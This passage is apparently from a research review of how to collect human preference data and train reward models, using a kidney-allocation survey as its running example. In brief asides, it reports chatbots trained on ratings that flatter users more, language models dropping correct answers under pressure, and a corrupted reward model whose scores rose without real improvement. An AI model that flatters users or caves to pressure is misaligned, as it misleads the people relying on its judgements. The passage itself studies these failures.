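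### Designs that would detect an influence

One approach is to interview everyone in the kidney survey twice, a few weeks apart, and randomly give half of them a different interviewer the second time. Suppose a person's two records lead to the same prediction for 80% of new pairs when the interviewer stays the same, but for only 70% when the interviewer changes. Changing the interviewer then accounts for about 10 percentage points of disagreement. The interviewers should include people and language models from different developers, since two similar models might steer respondents in the same direction and so appear to agree.

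A researcher can also vary the first example. Half the respondents might begin with a man who has waited seven years for a kidney, and the other half with a mother of young children who has just joined the list. After otherwise identical interviews, everyone judges the same new pairs, in which waiting time conflicts with dependents, and judges them again a month later. These invented results show the share who favour the patient with the longer wait:

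| Effect of the first example | Man first, same day | Mother first, same day | Man first, a month later | Mother first, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Temporary | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Lasting | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Retesting people and varying the starting example work much better together. Without the retest, a study could not distinguish a temporary effect of the example from a lasting one. If everyone saw the same example, a retest would miss the lasting effect because everyone's answers would look stable. Those answers could also be perfectly consistent with one another, like the prices that students based on an arbitrary number.

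They also need more people in each group than these interview studies had. If everyone judges a single pair, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. Blair and colleagues had 30 participants, enough for two groups of 15, and with groups that small the difference would have to be roughly 50 points. Asking each person about several pairs helps, but less than getting the extra answers from new people, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

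The respondent may welcome even a lasting influence, so the researcher should ask her. A month after the interview, the researcher could show her two short descriptions of her view, one based on her answers before the interview and one on her answers after it, without saying which is which. She would then say which one a system should follow, and why. The researcher should also tell her what the interviewer suggested. If she says she had overlooked the dependents and is glad somebody mentioned them, that supports using the later view. If she can't say why working hours began to matter to her, the earlier view may be safer to follow.

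Her approval is weaker evidence if she would have approved of almost anything. The same doubt applies to the PRISM participants who agreed with their old statements. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt well represented by their card, but the system had already merged similar cards, so many participants were approving one that came from someone else's interview. The kidney survey could include a third description, taken from another respondent with different priorities, to show how readily people approve of any sensible view.

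## Turning answers into a training signal

A system cannot act on people's answers directly. Researchers first have to convert them into utilities, or into a reward model that also scores outcomes nobody asked about. Some errors in the answers only make a preference look weaker than it is, while others make it look reversed.

### Fitting utilities to choices

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the utilities that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose a respondent sees the same two patients ten times and chooses Patient A nine times. If p is her chance of choosing A each time, the probability of her answers is proportional to

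p⁹ × (1 − p)

This is largest when p = 0.9. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in utility then gives

u_A − u_B = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

If she had chosen A all ten times, the best-fitting difference would be infinite, because every increase would make her answers more probable. Developers avoid this by penalising very large scores or stopping training early.

Most pairs in a real dataset appear only once, so a reward model has to learn from many different pairs together. For each pair, the model is trained to reduce the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. The loss is 0.29 if P was 75% and 1.39 if P was 25%. Each training step pushes the chosen option's score up relative to the other's, in proportion to 1 − P, so the push is three times as strong when P was 25% as when it was 75%. This helps the model correct its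 mistakes, but it also gives wrong labels the most influence on pairs the model would otherwise get right.

When people compare two clips of a robot's behaviour, their choices constrain the order of the clips but do not fix the reward for each step, even if the choices are perfect. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points this out, and also asks people to label their reasons and trains the reward model to predict them.

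The formula may also describe people's choices wrongly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier evidence that choices between short clips fit the regret model from the previous section better than the partial return model. It therefore uses comparisons between whole journeys that begin and end in the same state, where the two models no longer conflict. However, comparing whole journeys makes it harder for a learner to tell which steps earned the reward.

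### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a respondent would choose Patient A 90% of the time, but 10% of her answers end up in the data the wrong way round. The recorded share for A is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The inferred difference in utility is then ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52 instead of 2.20. Patient A still comes out ahead, and this holds for any error rate below 50%. However, the same error rate shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones:

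| True share for A | Recorded share | True difference | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

The preference in the last row is about twice as strong as the one above it, but appears only 1.4 times as strong. A system that trades off outcomes would give too little weight to what people feel most strongly about, even though it ranked every pair correctly.

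A researcher who knows the error rate can correct for it. If the observed share is 82% and the error rate is 10%, the true share is (0.82 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.9. The researcher can estimate the error rate from easy pairs, but if they assume 10% and the true rate is 5%, the correction turns a 90% preference into a 95% one.

Errors that push everyone the same way are more dangerous. Suppose the true difference in favour of A is 0.5, so people would choose A about 62% of the time, but the wording of the question shifts the difference by −0.8, to −0.3. People then choose A only 43% of the time. With 100 answers, the 95% range for A's share runs from about 33% to 52%, so the researcher can still see that A might be ahead. With 10,000 answers, the range is 42% to 44%, so the wrong conclusion looks certain.

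The effect of position on the page is easier to correct than the effect of wording. If patient A's true advantage is 0.5 and the patient on the left gets a bonus of 0.8, A's apparent advantage is 1.3 when A is on the left and −0.3 when A is on the right. The average of the two is the true value because swapping sides exactly reverses the effect. Switching between two wordings doesn't reverse the effect in this way, so their average need not be the true value.

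Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer statistical models could account for all this, for instance with separate terms for each annotator and each item. They agree that such models exist but argue that a missing preference and a preference that depends on wording need different treatments, not extra parameters in one noise model. Richer models can account for effects that the researcher varied and recorded, but if everyone saw the same wording, no model can separate its effect from what people want.

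### What to do with unstable items

The simplest treatment is to ask again. If three answers have independent 10% error rates, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly one is wrong:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Taking the majority of three answers therefore raises the accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, but only if the errors are independent. A respondent who misreads "years waiting" as the patient's remaining years will misread it all three times, and the majority will be right no more often than a single answer.

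When a bias shared by all the answers has reversed the stated preference, collecting more answers and taking the majority makes the result less accurate. In the wording example, a single answer favours A, the truly preferred patient, 43% of the time. The majority of three answers favours A 39% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 7%. Repeated questions should therefore use a new wording, or at least be asked on a new occasion.

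Since asking people costs money, some methods select which items to send them. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses a vision-language model to label pairs of behaviours, trains on the labels that look reliable, and refers the uncertain ones to people. This saves effort, but the model's uncertainty may not match a person's. For example, a respondent to a kidney survey can be unsure about a pair that the model labels with high confidence.

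If a dataset already contains repeated answers, an alternative is to weight each item by how consistently a person answers it. An item that the person always answers the same way might count fully, one with 75% stability might count half, and one with 50% stability might not count at all. With only a few repeats, the weights will be unreliable, because guessing alone can produce high stability. Weighting also reduces the influence of close pairs, which reveal the most about a person's trade-offs.

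Another problem with giving less weight to inconsistent people is that it changes whose views count. As an earlier section described, removing inconsistent annotators changed some majority verdicts about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

A learner can instead keep a probability distribution over possible utilities. Choosing A three times out of four and 750 times out of 1,000 both give a utility difference of 1.10. But if all values of p were equally likely beforehand, the 95% credible interval for the respondent's chance of choosing A runs from 28% to 95% after four choices and from 72% to 78% after 1,000. The first respondent needs more questions, but more questions won't remove the second's ambivalence, which is already clear.

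Distributions can also describe a population whose members disagree. Kirk and colleagues note that a developer then doesn't need to know which user gave which answer, but can no longer cater to individual users.

Finally, the system can abstain and leave the decision to a person or an agreed rule. If a wrong choice is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should act alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. A donated kidney does not keep for long, so the delay from a referral matters there. Abstaining works only if the system's uncertainty reflects how likely it is to be wrong. After 10,000 answers to one misleading question, its uncertainty would be too low for it to abstain. If the researcher had tried several wordings and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty, the system would have had reason to abstain.

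### Wrong labels in reward models

Wu, whose participants rarely objected to swapped responses, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. The test used 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators had marked the better response in each pair. Wu swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs and trained two reward models on the data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

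Wu measured the results on 8,552 new pairs in two ways. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response with the better label gets the higher score. The reward margin is the average difference between the two scores. The margin halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. Meanwhile, DeBERTa's accuracy, which started at about 67%, hardly moved:

| Labels swapped | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy |
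|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Random errors should have roughly this effect. Swapping labels makes preferences look weaker without reversing them, so a correct fit should produce smaller margins and leave most pairs in the right order. A halved margin therefore doesn't mean that half the model's judgements are wrong, but small flaws in the scores matter more because the differences between scores are smaller.

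The model trained with 10% of labels swapped disagreed with the one trained on the original labels about 11% of pairs, rising to 20% with 30% swapped. The swaps may not explain all of this, since two models trained on the original labels would presumably disagree about some pairs too. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

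Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, then did the same with the 30% that had the largest margins. Swapping labels on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping them on the clear pairs left most of it intact. DeBERTa's predictions changed on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were mislabeled and on 23% when the clear pairs were.

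Wu considers this a warning about ordinary annotation, because people are most likely to waver on close pairs. But someone who wavers gets a close pair wrong only about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group. Reversing them all resembles a shared bias on close pairs more than indecision, and has a correspondingly severe effect on training.

To see whether the damage would reach users, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the best one. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. When half the labels had been swapped, the selected responses were no better than random ones, as expected, since such labels contain no information about which response people preferred. But the corrupted reward model's own scores still rose as the number of available responses increased,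 so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because a reward model also did the final scoring, the result does not show how people would have rated the selected responses.

We don't know how close real datasets come to these error rates. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between HH-RLHF's creators and their annotators that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong. But if both groups made independent errors at that rate, they would agree about 75–82% of the time. To agree only 63% of the time, each group would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time, unless many of the disagreements reflected different values rather than errors.

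### Questions nobody asked

A respondent in the kidney survey judges a few dozen pairs of patients, and the system has to predict her answers to millions of others. A weighted sum of features lets it calculate a prediction for any pair. For the invented respondent from the first section, the weights are 0.8 for each elderly dependent and 0.1 for each year of life. Her survey included no patient with more than three dependents, but the model can still score a patient with eight. Those dependents add 6.4 to his score, as much as 64 extra years of life would. She might consider this absurd, but none of her answers contradicts it.

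Researchers usually test a reward model on randomly selected pairs held out of training, which are the same kind of pair as those in the training data. A harder test would hold out a whole category, such as every patient with three dependents, and check whether the model still predicts people's choices. The model can also rely on a feature that merely accompanies what people value. If better answers in the training data were usually longer, it may learn to reward length, and random test pairs will not expose the mistake because they follow the same pattern.

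One remedy is to ask about the cases where the model is most likely to go wrong. ReQueST, the 2019 method from the first section, generates imagined behaviour for this purpose. Reddy and colleagues had it look for sequences that maximise

usefulness + λ × ln(probability of the sequence)

The useful sequences are the four kinds listed in the first section. To find sequences whose reward is uncertain, the system looks for ones on which several reward models disagree. Sequences with high predicted reward can reveal behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly, and those with low predicted reward provide examples of dangers that a careful agent would never encounter. The number λ controls how realistic the sequences have to be.

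The best setting of λ depended on the task. In the navigation task, the system needed to be able to generate unrealistic sequences, because the agent started training far from the trap and would rarely have reached it. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were similar, the system did best with realistic sequences. But simulated users can label a bizarre image as easily as an ordinary one, so these experiments did not measure how much a person's confusion would hurt the results.

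### People who label imagined behaviour

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with people. An agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. To train the reward model, contractors then watched clips generated by the simulator and sketched a curve showing how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. They drew 500 sketches, then 200 more for clips that the first reward model had scored very high or very low. The sketches took ten hours in total.

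In the environment with the cliff edge, the resulting agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often than one trained by ordinary trial and error, and it ate two of the three apples on average. Most of the remaining falls happened while contractors were exploring. But Rahtz and colleagues had told the contractors to give higher rewards near an apple and negative ones near danger. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a given standard to imagined behaviour, but it was not designed to find out what they value.

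Later researchers have mostly tried to make the questions less time-consuming or more informative. In ReQueST, the user has to wait while the system calculates each new set of clips. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) instead let the user drive a car in a learned simulator for a few minutes. They cut the clips from these drives, which include crashes. The user compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice.

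The user's reason for preferring a clip determines how strong a preference the model should learn. The target probability might be 1 if the other clip is unsafe, and 0.75 if the reason is an ordinary one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a score difference of 1.10, while a target of 1 makes the difference grow without limit. In tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that these justifications could make the agent safer, but sometimes worsened its performance or another aspect of safety. The user supplies only the category of reason, and the researchers choose the probability assigned to it.

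Other methods change what the user sees. *CRED* (2026) varies the surroundings as well as the behaviour, since two routes that look equally good on an open road may differ sharply beside a school. *PRIMT* (2025) has language models alter a few steps of a preferred behaviour. If a language model judges the altered version to be worse, the reward model learns that those steps mattered. The method therefore extends human preferences with a machine's guesses about them.

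*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) goes furthest from real behaviour. Its method, EARS, describes an outcome only by the totals of a few features, which for pandemic policy might be the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. Language models propose the features and their likely ranges, and the system draws values at random from those ranges. It then presents for comparison the pair of outcomes it is most uncertain about, chosen from pairs that differ in at most two features. The resulting questions closely resemble those in the kidney survey.

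The team evaluated EARS by comparing how its learned reward and a known true reward ranked 500 simulated histories. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same order. In one insulin-dosing task, EARS scored 0.85 when a language model answered the comparisons from a written description of the goals. A language model that wrote the reward function directly from the same description scored 0.27. In one of the traffic tasks, EARS did worse than the directly written reward function.

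No people answered the comparisons in these tests, and the team says it does not know whether people can judge imagined histories that may be physically impossible. For example, a respondent might wonder how a country could have no lockdown and almost no critical cases during a pandemic, and her answer to the comparison may depend on the explanation she imagines.

### Training on one person's answers or everyone's

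A developer also has to decide whose answers to use for a given user. Kirk and colleagues tested this with the 530 PRISM participants who returned after two years. Each participant talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. The first was the original model, and the second was the same model with a written description of the participant in its instructions. The third, the pooled version, had further training on everyone's earlier ratings. The fourth, the personalised version, had this training too, but it also produced ten short numerical codes for each participant, which the system placed in front of that person's messages.

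| Version | Chosen after its first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

(The ratings ran from 0 to 100, and random choice among the four would give each version 25%.)

The participants' old ratings still captured some of what mattered to them two years later. But most of the benefit came from pooling everyone's answers. Personalised training added only about 1.5 rating points, and participants did not rank the personalised version first significantly more often than the pooled one. This fits the earlier finding that stated priorities barely improved predictions of PRISM ratings. People may largely want the same things from a chatbot, or a few conversations may be too little to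 learn how they differ. A better test would give some participants a version personalised for a stranger and see whether they noticed.

The training also taught the model habits that people reward but may not want. Both trained versions wrote longer responses, and each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by about 1.6. The personalised version kept some of its advantage over the original after the researchers controlled for length. The trained versions also flattered users more and behaved more like friends, and participants tended to rate both traits highly. Kirk and colleagues warn that such traits may be bad for people in the long run, and researchers cannot detect this from ratings given minutes after a conversation.

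### Simulated users

Because asking people is expensive, developers often test such methods on language models that simulate users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, imitate each participant using their demographics, values and written wishes. It ranked the four versions after reading the participant's actual conversations in one condition and after holding its own in the other.

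The four versions' popularity among the simulated users correlated almost perfectly with their popularity among real people, although a high correlation is not hard to reach with only four items. The simulated users were poor substitutes for individual participants. They picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32.3% after having conversations of their own, compared with 25% for random choice.

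People did not agree perfectly with themselves either. When Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the person gave directly, the favourite matched 68.8% of the time. Both simulations fell far below this. The figure compares two kinds of answer from the same sitting, so it doesn't measure stability over time. People might agree with themselves more if they answered twice in the same format, or less if they answered again a month later.

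Some of the simulated users' preferences had nothing to do with the people they were simulating. After holding their own conversations, they favoured the first version 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time, while real participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users also chose different topics, preferring general policy debates to divisive questions such as abortion. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have developed better ways to simulate people, so these figures do not establish a limit on what simulation can do.

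Repeating a question to a language model can give a misleading impression of stability. Wu asked 15 models to choose between responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false claim. But when Wu had the models first state their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time instead of 1.5%. Its corrections had apparently relied on matching the claim against its own earlier text. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time. A language model's labels therefore need the same checks as a person's, with each repetition in a fresh conversation.

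### Accuracy relative to self-agreement

A model cannot be expected to predict a person's answers perfectly when she doesn't repeat them perfectly. In the kidney studies, for example, models made more errors on people whose own answers were unstable. One way to allow for this is to divide the model's match with a person's answers by her agreement with herself when she answers the same questions again. If the model matches 68% of her answers and she repeats 80% of them, its relative accuracy is

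0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85

This is fairer than the raw 68%, but the ratio can make poor predictions look good. Another model might match 51% of the answers of someone who repeats only 60% of hers. Its relative accuracy is also 0.85, although it is barely better than a coin. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both numbers separates the two cases:

(0.68 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.60 and (0.51 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.10

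In PRISM-X, the simulated users who read the real conversations have a relative accuracy of 0.401 / 0.688, or 0.58. The same correction, subtracting the 25% expected by chance among four versions from both numbers, lowers it to 0.34.

A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than her own repeated answers do. Suppose she departs from her usual answer 11.3% of the time on every question. Two of her answers will then agree 80% of the time, but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 88.7% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 1.11. If she instead always gives the same answer on 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, she still agrees with herself 80% of the time, but no model can do better than 80%. A relative accuracy of 0.85 therefore leaves more room for improvement in the first case than in the second.

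The ratio also does not show which answers the model gets wrong. A wrong prediction matters little to a respondent who was nearly indifferent, but may matter a lot to one with a firm conviction. A bias shared by the respondent and the model does not lower the ratio at all. If a respondent always picks the patient on the left and the researcher never swaps the sides, she agrees with herself perfectly, and a model that has learned to pick the left-hand patient will have a relative accuracy of 1. A report should therefore give the model's match with her answers, her self-agreement and the chance level separately, and break the match down by how stable her answers were.

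### A checklist for preference datasets

Most datasets lack the repeated items and varied wordings needed to check what their labels mean, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. Someone deciding whether to train on one can look for the following:

- **The original questions.** The dataset should include the full instructions, the wording and the available answers. A label such as "A is better" means little if nobody knows whether the question was about helpfulness, fairness or personal taste.
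- **Repeated items.** The same person should have answered some questions again, preferably in another session. The documentation should say how many times, since the score for guessing depends on it.
- **Varied wording and random order.** Look for equivalent questions in different words, and for a record of which version each person saw and where each option appeared.
- **Easy and close pairs.** Easy pairs help estimate carelessness. Errors on close pairs did the most damage in Wu's experiments, so an average error rate for the whole dataset is not enough.
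- **Ways to decline.** Check whether people could say that they had no view or could not compare the options, and whether the dataset keeps those answers apart from ties.
- **Deleted disagreements.** Developers often filter out items on which annotators disagree. This makes the remaining labels look more reliable and can remove the hardest moral questions.
- **Individual records.** Anonymous codes for annotators make it possible to tell a divided population from wavering individuals. Several items on the same value also help reveal whether people understand a term such as "harmful" differently.
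- **The source of each label.** Labels from language models should be marked as such, along with any from people who were following a scoring rule.
- **A path back to the raw answers.** Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, went unnoticed for months. Corrected ratings selected a different preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and the bug came to light only when someone inspected the data by hand.
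- **Tests on new kinds of question.** Results on randomly chosen pairs say little about outcomes outside the range of the survey. The best evidence is a test in which people judged cases of a kind that the training data left out.
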